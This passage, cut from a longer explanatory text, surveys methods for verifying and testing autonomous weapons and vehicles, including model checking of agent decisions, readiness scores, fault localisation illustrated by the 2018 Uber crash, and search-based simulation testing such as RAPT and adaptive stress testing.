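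Even the explicit rules are easy to get wrong. Kwik and colleagues' formula for Article 57(3) selects target X if the two targets offer similar advantages and X would cause less harm, and otherwise selects target Y. Suppose X is a headquarters with an advantage of 10 and a harm of 1, and Y is a truck with an advantage of 2 and a harm of 8. Article 57(3) does not apply to this pair because the advantages are not similar, but the formula, read literally, selects the truck. If the programmer swaps the labels, it selects the headquarters. When the formula selects the truck, a proportionality test with a threshold of 1 would reject it, and the system might attack nothing. The paper's prose describes the Article 57(3) test correctly. It is a position paper about a hypothetical system and leaves verification to later work, for which it proposes statistical tests of the learned part and a formal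 and legal check of the rules.

### Checking every decision

Model checking is one way to formally check targeting rules written as explicit logic. A model checker explores every state that a program can reach and tests whether a stated property holds in all of them. If the property fails, the checker returns the steps that led to the failure.

In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013), Dennis, Fisher and colleagues applied the method to what computer scientists call agents, which are programs built from beliefs, goals and plans. A belief is a stored statement about the system or its surroundings, so the set of beliefs is a simple world model. A goal is a state that the program tries to reach. A plan is a list of steps that the program carries out when a trigger occurs and a condition on its beliefs is true.

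The researchers used a checker called AJPF, which runs the agent's actual code and can return to any earlier point in a run to take a different branch. They read from the code which beliefs the sensors could supply, rather than simulating the outside world, and the checker tried every combination of those beliefs each time the agent acted. The number of combinations stayed manageable because a separate layer of software had already turned continuous readings, such as fuel pressure, into yes-or-no statements, such as "this thruster is broken". If the loitering munition's reasoning received ten yes-or-no beliefs instead of ten conditions with ten values each, the checker would have to try 1,024 combinations at each step rather than ten billion.

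One of their agents controls a satellite that has to take the middle position in a line of satellites. The property they checked was that if the agent always receives a plan when it asks for one, and if carrying out the plan always leads it to believe that it has arrived, then it will eventually believe that it is holding the middle position. In logic, this is

*PlanningSucceeds(middle) ∧ PlanExecutionSucceeds(middle) ⇒ ◇B maintaining(middle)*

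where ∧ means "and", ⇒ means "implies", ◇ means "at some future moment" and *B* means "the agent believes". AJPF explored 33 states in 10 seconds and confirmed the property. The work grew quickly once thrusters could fail:

| Failures the checker could introduce | What it proved, if planning succeeds | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The agent eventually believes it is in position | 33 | 10 s |
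| One thruster | The same, if plans work and switching fuel lines always repairs the thruster | 2,890 | 7 min 19 s |
| Three thrusters | The agent eventually believes it is in position or that a thruster is broken | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |

The team could not prove the stronger result in the second row for three thrusters, because the state space became too large to build in a reasonable time.

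Before the proofs, the researchers had tested the satellite software in simulation, with deliberate hardware faults, and on a physical test rig. The checker still found situations that the code did not handle and that this testing had missed, which is good evidence for the method. For example, a thruster might break just after the agent had abandoned a manoeuvre, or a repaired thruster might report a second fault. The team wrote extra plans for these cases.

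Unlike the zero-failure test, a proof of this kind needs no operational profile, because it covers rare combinations of inputs as fully as common ones. Even if an enemy chooses the situation, the proof still covers the agent's reasoning, provided the inputs the agent receives are one of the combinations the checker tried.

The 2013 paper's other examples, rescue robots and a car's cruise control, are not weapons, and much of the group's work on ethical choices concerns civilian aircraft. *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) considers a machine that may have to break a rule. Arkin's drone can nearly always hold its fire, but an uncrewed aircraft in an emergency has to land somewhere, and every available place may be bad. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) describes an agent called ETHAN that handles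 such choices. A planner proposes several courses of action and marks each with the principles it would violate, and the agent chooses according to a fixed ranking of those principles. The checker confirmed that ETHAN picks a plan that violates a principle only if all the other options are worse. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) recounts an example in which this meant that the aircraft would land on a public road only if no empty field was available.

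*Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) explores how to build a governor-like component for a robot in a form that AJPF can check. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) recommends, as a design rule, that engineers give a system's high-level decisions to a symbolic component of this kind to make those decisions verifiable.

### What a proof covers

An engineer would like to prove □¬*bad*, which means that nothing bad ever happens (□ means "at all future moments" and ¬ means "not"). Dennis and colleagues prove □*B*¬*bad*, which means that the agent always believes that nothing bad is happening. The second property can hold while the first fails, because the agent's beliefs can be false. If a neural network labels a mobile crane as a missile launcher and the other conditions for an attack are met, the agent will attack the crane even if the proof of the second property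 is correct.

A checker finds a fault only if testers choose a property that the fault violates. Suppose they ask it to prove that the hypothetical munition, which treats a missing radio reply as "no friendly units here", never attacks when it believes friendly units are nearby. The program passes, because each timeout produces the belief that there are none. If they ask for a proof that the munition never attacks without having received a reply, the checker tries the branch with no reply and finds the fault almost at once. But someone has to think of that second property, and anyone who did might have noticed the fault without a checker. The Patriot's broad criteria have the same problem. A checker could have shown that they matched a descending aircraft with a silent transponder, but only if testers had thought to check that case.

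Dennis and colleagues' guarantees cover the system's decisions, not its effects on the world. They argue that nobody can exhaustively verify a system together with its real environment. A model of the whole world would contain assumptions in its code that users might never find, so they prefer to state the assumptions in the theorem, where everyone can read them. For example, they proved that a rescue robot searching a grid of nine squares will find a trapped person if its sensors and motors work correctly and the person does not move. The proof fails without the last condition. Engineers can then examine each assumption by other means, and they suggest adding probabilities where an assumption holds only most of the time.

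This is a good answer for a satellite, whose sensors nobody is trying to deceive. In war, an enemy will try to deceive the sensors with decoys and netting, so most of the risk may lie in the proof's assumption that the sensors are correct. The 2013 paper also excludes malicious agents that send conflicting messages. The proof is still useful because it lets testers concentrate their limited trials on perception.

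A badly coded legal term is harder to detect than a false belief. A checker could prove that a program follows Kwik and colleagues' formula for Article 57(3) exactly, even though the program would still choose the truck. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026), which also uses AJPF, suggests translating the verified properties into ordinary language so that people without training in logic can compare them with what they wanted. A military lawyer who read "if the advantages differ, select the second target" would probably object, but would still need another way to decide what value of *p* to accept.

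Another objection, from *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020), is that an uncrewed vehicle's context and permitted policies change during operation, and model checkers could not handle such changes in real time. AJPF checks the same code that the agent will run, but does so before the mission, so it does not slow the agent down. If a commander changes the rules of engagement during the mission, the proof no longer applies unless it already covered the new rules. A team can prepare for some changes in advance, as in an example from *Specifying Agent Ethics* where AJPF searched three alternative rankings.

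### ASIMOV and readiness scores

Proofs don't check perception or the content of the rules, so someone still has to test the complete weapon. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, is funding attempts to measure how well a weapon follows legal and ethical rules in simulation. DARPA (2024) announced seven contracts under its ASIMOV programme, which builds benchmarks, not weapons. The programme's manager, T. J. Klausutis, said that nobody knew whether the task was "even possible". Keller reports in *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy* that the programme has two phases and lasts 24 months. In January 2026 the programme's web page, DARPA's *ASIMOV*, listed aims but no results.

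Arkin has returned to the subject with DARPA funding in *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, where he, Wagner and colleagues propose a score called an autonomous readiness level. They divide the claim that the weapon acts ethically into five claims based on the Pentagon's AI principles, which require AI systems to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. They divide these further until each claim is small enough to test directly, producing a form of assurance case. The score combines the difficulty of the mission, the capabilities documented in the weapon's design and the weapon's behaviour in many simulated variants of the mission.

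Each of the five principles gets a number and, where it applies, a letter. For the first principle, 0 means the proposed use is illegal, 1 means it meets the legal minimum as a military lawyer defines it, and higher numbers mean a percentage improvement on that minimum. The letter A marks a weapon that deliberately reduces civilian harm more than the law requires. The paper again uses the example of the convoy beside the hospital, but it reports no test results.

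A related benchmark, *REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026), does have results. The paper acknowledges DARPA funding without naming ASIMOV, though several of the researchers work for Kitware, one of ASIMOV's seven contractors. They tested a simulated quadcopter that searches an area for military equipment, such as a mobile radar, and reports what it finds. The 215 test configurations varied the direction of approach, the concealment, and the number and closeness of civilians. The drone classified objects well and usually completed its mission, but it often marked targets close to bystanders, even in easy configurations. The researchers concluded that nobody should deploy it where civilians are likely to be present.

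According to the paper, the drone engages a target when it has sufficient detection confidence, several views from different angles and consistent labels from one camera frame to the next. None of these conditions concerns bystanders, so the fault revealed by the benchmark was probably just a missing rule, which a governor could supply.

The scoring method can also give a drone a higher score for failing a task. The score for a group of tasks is the difficulty of the easiest one that the drone passed. In the paper's worked example, the drone first passes three tasks with difficulties of 30, 50 and 80 and scores 30. In a second run it fails the easiest task and scores 50. Its average is 40, whereas a drone that passed every task in both runs would average 30. Diller and colleagues report the failure separately, in a "confidence" figure that is really a pass rate and falls from 100 to 83 per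 cent. An officer who compared these two drones by readiness level alone would choose the one that had failed a task.

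## Locating a fault inside the decision

Readiness levels and pass rates measure outcomes, so developers learn little from them about which step in a decision to repair. In *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018) at the Institute for Defense Analyses proposed a way to find that step. The institute holds that the normal sequence of tests cannot cover every decision an autonomous system could face. The paper starts from a related claim, that black-box tests alone cannot establish whether such a system's decisions are dependable.

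Their reasons are that the state space is too large for testers to try even a representative sample, and that a small change in the input can cause a large change in behaviour. Statistical sampling also requires an operational profile, which is probably unknown "even in the absence of an adversary".

The unknown profile is the better reason, because the zero-failure test needs no more trials for a large state space than for a small one. Once instrumentation has exposed a faulty step, testers can work out what triggers it, even though they still don't know the profile. They can then ask whether an enemy could produce that trigger, which is easier than estimating how often every possible situation will occur. The answer can affect a whole army, because machines with the same design and training are likely to fail in the same way, possibly all at once.

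### What testers have to record

Suppose the loitering munition attacks a mobile crane. To find out whether perception or reasoning failed, testers need a record of what the camera sent to the image software and how the world model changed as a result. They compare that change with the designers' specification of what perception should have produced from the same image. Perception failed if the new entry is "missile launcher", whereas reasoning failed if the entry is "crane" and the munition still inferred a permitted target. The specification has to fit the mission, because an error in an entry that no later step uses, such as the crane's colour, does no harm.

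To separate poor reasoning from a bad choice, testers record the conclusions that reached the selection software, the actions it considered and the one it took. They check the conclusions against the true situation, and the action against the mission's goals and priorities. A choice is bad, in Sparrow and colleagues' sense, if it conflicts with those goals even though the system's picture of the situation was complete and correct. Suppose the munition attacks the launcher, and a school bus is beside it at the moment of impact. The fault lies in selection if the munition correctly predicted that the bus would be there, and in reasoning if it wrongly predicted that the bus would turn off the road.

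The world model can be incorrect, meaning that it contradicts the facts, or incomplete, meaning that it lacks something a good decision requires, even though everything in it may be true. Better algorithms will not help when the model is incomplete. For example, a car that decides how to brake based on wheel grip might do better on ice if it also stored the temperature or the type of road surface. Information can also be too coarse. Knowing that it rained in the past week is less useful than knowing that it has been raining for half an hour.

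Testers can find errors in the system's model by comparing its stored entries with the facts, but this check doesn't reveal missing information. For that, they have to add the missing information and see whether the decisions improve. They should do this early in development, because the system may need another sensor.

If a learned component is at fault, the developer has to find out whether to change the algorithm or the training data. A network whose training examples of cats were all house cats or tigers will probably do badly with cougars, even if its code has no bugs. Testers need the training examples and their labels as well as the network's errors. They can retrain the network after changing only the data or only the algorithm, and see which change removes the errors.

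Rare targets make this comparison difficult. Suppose a developer has 20 photographs of an unusual launcher and repeats each one 50 times so that the training set contains enough launchers. Developers usually hold back some images for testing. But if the developer picks these at random from the 1,000 copies, practically every one will have a duplicate in the training set, and a network that has memorised the 20 photographs would pass the test.

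### Faults to fix, trade off or endure

Finding the faulty stage does not guarantee that anyone can repair it. Sparrow and colleagues illustrate this with a Doppler radar that looks for targets on the ground. Such a radar measures how fast an object is approaching or receding by the change in the frequency of its echo, which is

*Δf = 2vf / c*

where *v* is the object's speed towards the radar, *f* is the radar's frequency and *c* is the speed of light. At 10 gigahertz, a vehicle approaching at 20 metres per second shifts the echo by about 1,330 hertz, which makes it easy to distinguish from the stationary background. If the radar misses such vehicles, something is wrong with its implementation, and engineers should be able to fix it at no cost to performance elsewhere.

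A vehicle moving at 1 metre per second shifts the echo by only 67 hertz, and wind can cause false alarms at such speeds even when the radar works correctly. Raising the detection threshold reduces false alarms but makes the radar miss more real targets, so someone has to decide which mix of errors is preferable. A stationary vehicle may look the same on radar as an object in the background. There may be no design that can tell them apart within the limits on the radar's size, weight and power, in which case the user has to accept the fault.

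The right trade-off also depends on how common real targets are, so a threshold that suits one campaign may be a poor choice for the next. *Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020), a later roadmap from the same institute, gives the example of a machine that checks routes for mines. It raises the alarm on 99 per cent of mined routes and correctly clears 95 per cent of safe ones. If one route in 10 is mined, 69 per cent of its alarms are correct, but if one in 100 is mined, only 17 per cent are.

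For a radar, physics largely determines which faults developers can repair and which they have to accept. Sparrow and colleagues point out that most autonomous systems have no comparable theory to predict which problems are easy and which are hard. Developers could therefore spend months trying to repair a fault they have to accept, or settle for a trade-off when a repair was possible.

### The Uber crash, stage by stage

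On the evening of 18 March 2018, an experimental self-driving car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo to which Uber had added its own sensors and software, and a human operator was in the driver's seat. Three months later, Sparrow and colleagues had only press reports to go on, and they offered several explanations for the crash that they called speculative.

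The U.S. National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) later established what had happened inside the software from the detections, predictions and plans that the car had stored. The recorders on the Patriot units of 2003, by contrast, were reportedly not working. The NTSB's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), sets out the car's data in a timeline.

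The car detected objects with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Its software labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", and then gave it a goal based on the label. For a vehicle in a traffic lane, for instance, the goal was normally to follow the lane. The software predicted the object's path from this goal and the object's earlier positions, but whenever the label changed, it stopped using the earlier positions. It gave objects labelled "other" no goal and treated them as stationary. It also gave no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, although it could predict that they would cross if it kept the label "pedestrian" long enough to observe their movement.

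The last column of this table, which is not part of the NTSB's timeline, assigns each failure to a stage.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path and planned action | Stage at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No path | Perception |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary, outside the car's lane | Perception and reasoning |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | Perception and reasoning |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | Perception |
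| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and other | Alternately stationary and along the next lane | Perception and reasoning |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | Reasoning |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | Reasoning |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; steer around it to the right | Perception and reasoning |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; suppress braking for one second | Selection |
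| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; sound an alert and slow down gradually | Selection |

The sensors detected the woman when the car was about 107 metres away, but the software never labelled her as a pedestrian. The NTSB attributes this partly to a design that made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk. That design explains the missing goal better than the wrong label, since the software could identify pedestrians in general. Investigators cannot tell from the timeline whether the algorithm or the training data caused the mislabelling. They would have needed the training examples and retraining experiments to find out.

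Better labels alone might not have saved the pedestrian. She was pushing a bicycle, so the label "bicycle" was nearly right, but the software then predicted that the bicycle would travel along its lane. Her earlier positions showed her crossing the road from left to right, but the software had stopped using them to predict her path when the label changed. When it classified her as a stationary object 1.5 seconds before impact, it planned to pass her on the right, the side she was walking towards.

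The software first predicted a collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had defined an emergency as any situation requiring braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or an increase in braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over, because Uber worried that false alarms would cause violent braking. It didn't alert the operator when this second began. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision after that second, the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown, instead of braking as hard as it could to soften the impact. The car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour.

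Judging roughly from the recorded speeds, the car would have had to brake at about 2 metres per second squared to stop before reaching her when the radar first detected her, about 4 at 2.5 seconds before impact, and more than 8 when the software recognised the emergency. At 2.5 seconds it had about 48 metres left and could have stopped in about 42 within Uber's limits. If the software had predicted her path correctly at that moment, the car could therefore have stopped in time, even with the same rules for emergencies.

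Removing the one-second suppression alone, by contrast, would have done little. Even if the car had started to brake 1.2 seconds before impact, it would still have hit her at roughly 31 to 35 miles per hour, because Uber limited how fast braking could build up. The decisive failure was the prediction of her path, and the wrong and changing labels contributed to it.

### The guesses and the record

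Sparrow and colleagues suggested that the software might have misclassified the woman as something harmless, such as a plastic bag. It did misclassify her, but more often as a vehicle or a bicycle than as an unknown object. They also considered an error in her position relative to the road, which the timeline does not support. They suggested too that the software predicted she would be out of the way by the time the car arrived. The fault was at the prediction stage, as this implies, but the software had mostly predicted that she would never enter the car's lane. Their final suggestion, that the car had recognised the hazard but left the response to the driver because of frequent false alarms, is close to what happened in the last 1.2 seconds.

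Perception, reasoning and selection all failed within six seconds, though they had been presented as alternatives. An engineer who stopped looking after finding the first fault would have improved the labels but left in place the rule that ignored an object's earlier positions whenever its label changed.

In its finding on probable cause, the NTSB blamed the operator and did not name any of the three stages. The operator was streaming a video on her phone and looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond. The Board also criticised Uber for inadequate safety procedures and poor oversight of its operators. A diagnosis of the software alone would have missed all this. Sparrow and colleagues did consider the operator, however. They wrote that people are bad at staying alert for long periods with nothing to do, and questioned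 the reliance on safety drivers.

Uber revised the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and to allow it to predict that pedestrians would cross away from a crosswalk. Neither change had an obvious drawback, so both faults were ones that engineers could simply fix. The suppression of braking had looked like a trade-off against false alarms. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber removed the suppression and saw no increase in false hard braking, but by then the company was testing on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 miles per hour, so the result is weak evidence about busier and faster roads.

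Uber also ran the crash data through its new software and reported that the car would have recognised a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and started braking more than four seconds before it. The result supports the new version as a whole, but Uber had changed many things at once, so it does not show which change made the difference. Engineers could test corrections separately by replaying the data through the old software, giving it the right label in one run and letting it keep the earlier positions in another.

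The crash also supports Sparrow and colleagues' complaint about black-box tests. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. Even if every trip had been completed without a death, using the same software and no help from operators, the zero-failure formula would support an upper limit of only about one death in 16,700 trips. But the rule about earlier positions applied whenever a label changed, so an engineer could probably have found it in the records of an uneventful drive. Uber had a recorder and regularly reviewed video from its cars, but it did not compare the predicted paths with where people actually went.

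### Obstacles to recording a decision

Uber's car was unusually easy to analyse this way because its software had separate stages and used labels that people can read, and the car had room and power for recording equipment. Many weapons have less space, and some use software that is much harder to divide into stages.

Developers can train a single neural network end to end, so that it turns camera images directly into a steering command or a decision to attack. Such a network may have no point where perception ends and reasoning begins. Sparrow and colleagues concede in a footnote that some kinds of AI, and people in many circumstances, do not divide cleanly into the three stages. Porter and colleagues add that it is unclear what testers should record from a neural network apart from the first input and the final output, unless someone has already done serious work on how it reaches its decisions.

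They recommend building systems from modules that pass readable results to one another. Testers can then work backwards from a bad decision, varying parts of the recorded data until they find the module where the error arose. This is a sensible design rule, but it may mean giving up some performance if an end-to-end network works better. Even with modules, it can be unclear which one is at fault. Uber's rule about earlier positions took effect when perception changed a label, but it caused an error in the predicted path. An engineer could reasonably assign the fault to either stage, and the repair would be the same.

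Even a divided system may store its world model in a form that people cannot compare with the facts. In *The Status of Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEV&V) of Autonomous Systems*, Haugh, Sparrow and Tate (2018) call the measurement of internal states "cognitive instrumentation" and warn that the measurements are not an explanation. A complete record would be too complex to understand, and a small selection might leave out the cause. Methods for explaining neural networks try to supply the many steps between a list of numbers in one layer and the statement that the network recognises cats by their ears and colouring. Some researchers propose that the system report its own reasons, but Haugh and colleagues reply that testers would then have to check those reports against its internal states.

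The amount of data depends heavily on what testers keep. For example, labels and positions for 50 objects, at 100 bytes per object and ten updates a second, produce 180 megabytes an hour. A network that computes ten million intermediate values for each of 30 images a second, at two bytes per value, produces more than two terabytes an hour. A small munition could carry storage for the labels, but the equipment to record every intermediate value would use power and take up space and weight needed for the battery and warhead. Porter and colleagues suggest recording widely in early tests, when nobody knows which values matter, and narrowing the selection later. Testers should still be able to change what the recorder keeps, because an accident or a software update may require different data.

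They want this equipment included in the design from the beginning, along with secure ways to transmit and store its data. An enemy who read the data might work out how the weapon makes decisions, and one who altered it might corrupt the weapon's future training. Testers also need the legal right to inspect the software. According to Porter and colleagues, manufacturers' proprietary claims have already turned several otherwise transparent systems into black boxes.

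A built-in recorder could also collect evidence before anyone trusts the machine to act. Porter and colleagues propose that the armed forces first field a system under supervision with only its least risky functions switched on, and have it record what it would have done with the riskier ones. A munition could fly over real exercises and log the attacks it would have made, while a person kept control of the weapon. Testers would see its decisions in realistic conditions, but not how the other side would have reacted to the attacks.

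Such recordings can explain failures only in situations the machine has encountered. Haugh and colleagues therefore suggest adding cognitive instrumentation to the Range Adversarial Planning Tool, a program that puts autonomous software into a virtual environment and searches for conditions in which the software performs badly. The recordings would then help testers work out why it performs badly in those conditions.

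## Searching simulations for situations that cause failure

Military test ranges can run only a few live tests of each autonomous vehicle. *Delivering Test and Evaluation Tools for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles to the Fleet* (Mullins, Stankiewicz and colleagues, 2017) explains how the Range Adversarial Planning Tool (RAPT) uses simulations to choose those tests. Researchers at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) built RAPT and tried it mainly on small, unarmed underwater vehicles. Unlike a model checker, RAPT treats the vehicle's software as a black box, so testers can use it on proprietary code.

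RAPT searches for performance boundaries, which are situations where a small change causes a large change in what the vehicle does. In an example from *Search-Based Testing Methods for Evaluating the Resilience of Autonomous Unmanned Underwater Vehicles* (Mullins, Stankiewicz and Huntley, 2019), the vehicle collides with an obstacle. When the researchers move the obstacle from 0.80 to 0.79 on the map's scale, the vehicle avoids it, estimates that the way round is too long for its remaining fuel, and abandons the mission. Far from any boundary, the vehicle will almost certainly succeed or almost certainly fail, so the researchers consider an expensive live test there a waste.

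### The search loop

A test engineer first lists what may vary between scenarios, such as the positions of obstacles, the current and the starting time, and gives each parameter a range. The engineer also defines how to score a run, for example by whether the vehicle completed its mission and returned safely. The computer then simulates a first batch of scenarios and fits a surrogate model to the results, a fast approximation that predicts the outcomes of scenarios not yet simulated.

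To choose the next batch, the computer generates many candidate scenarios and rates each one. Mullins (2018), in *Adaptive Sampling Methods for Testing Autonomous Systems*, his doctoral dissertation, got the best results with a rating based on the simulated scenarios nearest to the candidate:

*M = σᵍ · dᵛ*

Here σ measures how much the outcomes of these neighbours differ, *d* is their average distance from the candidate, and the exponents *g* and *v* set the balance between the two. If the outcomes are categories rather than numbers, the share of neighbour pairs with different outcomes replaces σ. The first factor favours candidates near boundaries, and the second favours candidates far from points already tested. The computer simulates the highest-rated candidates, updates the model and repeats the process until it has completed the allotted number of runs.

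Finally, a clustering program groups the runs by outcome and pairs each run near a boundary with the most similar run that ended differently. The engineer can then look for the cause among the few differences between the two. In one pair, the main difference was the period in which the vehicle had to surface and transmit data. With the shorter period, the vehicle stopped searching sooner for a way past a barrier. This saved enough fuel to complete the mission, but the vehicle later got stuck and crossed a forbidden zone to get home.

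### A search with two parameters

In a hypothetical mission, an underwater vehicle has to survey an area and return against a current. The strength of the current and the length of the route each range from 0 to 100. The testers do not know that the battery runs out whenever the two numbers add up to more than 103.

The testers begin with a grid of 25 scenarios, using the values 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 for each parameter. The grid has 40 pairs of direct neighbours, and the midpoints between them are the candidates for the next round. The testers rate each midpoint using its two nearest simulated scenarios, with both exponents set to 1. If the two scenarios ended the same way, the disagreement is 0 and so is the rating. If they ended differently, the disagreement is 1 and the distance is 10, so the rating is 10. Only eight midpoints get a 10, all of them close to the boundary. The testers simulate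 these eight, then do two more rounds in which they simulate the midpoint between each success and the failure next to it.

| Round | New simulations | Outcomes | Gap between neighbouring success and failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 25 | 15 successes, 10 failures | 20 |
| 1 | 8 | 8 failures | 10 |
| 2 | 8 | 8 failures | 5 |
| 3 | 8 | 8 successes | 2.5 |

After 49 simulations, the testers know the boundary to within 2.5 units at eight places. Covering the whole area with a grid that fine would take 1,600 simulations.

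The same search can miss a second fault. Suppose a programming error also causes the vehicle to be lost whenever the current is between 15 and 25 and the route length is between 35 and 45. This region covers 1 per cent of the area but contains none of the 49 scenarios, and all the runs around it succeed, so every candidate inside it gets a rating of 0. Picking 49 scenarios at random would have given the testers a 39 per cent chance of hitting the region at least once. They therefore have to reserve some runs for the rest of the space. In his largest preparation for live tests, Mullins used 30,000 of 150,000 scenarios this way.

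### Results in simulation

Mullins compared his search with a Sobol sequence, a standard way of spreading scenarios evenly over a space. He ran the comparison on mathematical test functions with known boundaries and on a simulated underwater vehicle.

| System | Parameters | Evenly spread scenarios | Adaptive search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test function | 2 | 1,100 runs to cover 90% of the boundaries | 500 runs |
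| Test function | 3 | 26,200 runs to cover 90% of the boundaries | 12,100 runs |
| Underwater vehicle | 18 | 850,000 valid runs | 883,000 valid runs, on average about 10% closer to a boundary |

The search roughly halved the number of runs needed for the test functions, but the gain for the vehicle was smaller. The vehicle's true boundaries were unknown, so Mullins could measure only how close together the paired scenarios were and how the runs were distributed. The adaptive search found at least 50 per cent more examples of the rarer boundaries, such as the one between complete success and complete failure. But a million runs cannot densely cover 18 parameters, since a grid with three values per parameter would need 387 million. Mullins calculated that a distance of 0.01 in the search's units could mean moving a small obstacle by 457 metres, in an operating area three kilometres wide.

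Parameters that don't affect the outcome also make the search less precise. In a test that added such parameters, the basic method lost about 90 per cent of its precision (the share of runs that fall near a boundary). Mullins then had the computer estimate how strongly each parameter affected the outcome and shrink the range of the unimportant ones. This reduced the loss to about 15 per cent, and he used the corrected version for the vehicle.

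He had given the simulated vehicle poor decision-making so that all the outcomes would be common. This makes the comparison easier to run but weakens it as evidence about finished weapons. If a munition fails in one scenario out of 100,000, a first batch of 1,000 random scenarios has a 99 per cent chance of containing no failure. If the only score is success or failure, every candidate then gets the same rating of 0. A continuous score, such as how close the munition came to hitting a bystander, would differ between candidates and so could guide the search.

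The choice of score also determines which boundaries the search can find. In one of the laboratory's scenarios with random currents and navigation errors, the vehicle returned safely in half of the runs and hit an obstacle in the other half. Small errors in its estimate of its own position changed its decision about whether it had enough fuel to continue. The score for mission success varied less in this scenario than in less interesting ones, but the vehicle's closest distance to the survey area varied sharply. For a weapon, a search that scores only hits on the target would overlook a boundary between runs in which people beside the target are spared and runs in which they are killed.

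Random variation can also hide boundaries. When Mullins and colleagues blurred the boundaries of a test function until the outcomes overlapped almost everywhere, the adaptive search did no better than evenly spread scenarios. They could repeat each scenario and average the results, but running each one ten times would leave only a tenth as many different scenarios for the same number of simulation runs.

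### Five boundaries at sea

In November 2017, the team tested scenarios from RAPT at the Navy's range at Keyport, in Washington state. They had varied 13 parameters to produce about 123,000 usable simulations of a mission for the Iver2, a torpedo-shaped vehicle about 1.5 metres long. They had time for only 24 runs in the water, so they chose five pairs of scenarios, with the two scenarios in each pair on opposite sides of a boundary.

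The tidal data in the simulation had "almost no relationship" to the actual currents, and the vehicle's speed also differed from the simulated speed. Two pairs behaved as predicted, although bad weather limited one to a single run. A third pair showed the expected change of behaviour, but the vehicle took a different path afterwards. In the remaining two pairs, both scenarios fell on the same side of the boundary until the team changed the battery level or the transmission period. Mullins had expected trouble with these two because he had simulated 2,000 slight variations of each chosen scenario and found other boundaries nearby.

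This is fairly good evidence that the boundaries were real, and Mullins says nobody had previously used search-based testing to design field tests. But the team had picked boundaries it expected to be reproducible, and left out some software faults that appeared only at random because they would have taken too long to test. The Iver2 also had no sonar to detect obstacles, so the software received simulated detections of imaginary forbidden zones. The trials therefore tested navigation and decisions but not the perception of obstacles.

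### Later uses and faster simulations

Mullins reported that the Navy had received the software and would use it to design more tests of underwater vehicles. The trade publisher UST Media lists RAPT among tools that are "already available and in use". Johns Hopkins APL says its newer Performance Analysis Toolset measures how well an uncrewed surface vessel follows the international rules for preventing collisions at sea. Such scores could give a search a more useful target than whether two ships collided.

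Running the simulations usually takes most of the time in a search, since a mission can last hours and some software cannot run faster than real time. Mullins therefore trained neural networks to imitate the vehicle's decisions, so that the search could use a faster copy. But if the copy has different faults from the real software, the search selects the wrong scenarios. Feng, Feng and colleagues (2020) study this mismatch for civilian cars in *Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles*. They start with an approximate model of the car, then use the result of each test of the real software to improve the choice of the next scenario. In a case where another car cuts in, this made the evaluation faster by a few orders of magnitude. Researchers are still working on the problem, for example in *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode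 Surrogate Adaptation* (2025), which cites the work on RAPT.

### The most probable path to a failure

RAPT's rating does not account for how probable a scenario is. Adaptive stress testing, developed for civil aviation, searches for the most probable sequence of events that ends in a failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) explains why probability matters with the example of an oncoming car that swerves into the tested car's lane at the last moment. A search can almost always cause a crash this way, but no driver could have avoided it, so the engineers learn little about their own car.

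The simulator contains the system under test and its surroundings. At each time step, a learning program picks a disturbance, such as a gust of wind, an error in a sensor or a movement by another vehicle. The testers have assigned a probability to each disturbance. The program tries to make the product of these probabilities,

*p(x₀) · p(x₁) · p(x₂) · …*

as large as possible, on condition that the sequence ends in a failure. Suppose one collision needs a pilot to react late three times in a row, each with a probability of 1 in 10, while another needs a single freak gust with a probability of 1 in 100,000. The first sequence has a probability of 1 in 1,000, so the program reports that one.

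The program learns by reinforcement, trying many sequences and repeating the choices that earned high rewards. It receives a large reward for a failure and, at each step, the logarithm of that step's probability, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities. If a run ends without a failure, the program loses points according to how far the run was from one, so it loses fewer when an aircraft passes at 600 feet than at 6,000. This penalty guides the search even before it has found a failure, which matters for a mature system that rarely fails.

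Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, a decision-support system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close, and leaves the pilots to carry out the instruction. They searched for near mid-air collisions, which *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) defines as two aircraft passing within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. Because the prototype was a compiled program with a hidden internal memory, the search worked by choosing the starting numbers of the simulator's random-number generator. It could return to any earlier moment by replaying the same numbers. The team reported the failures to the developers while ACAS X was still in development.

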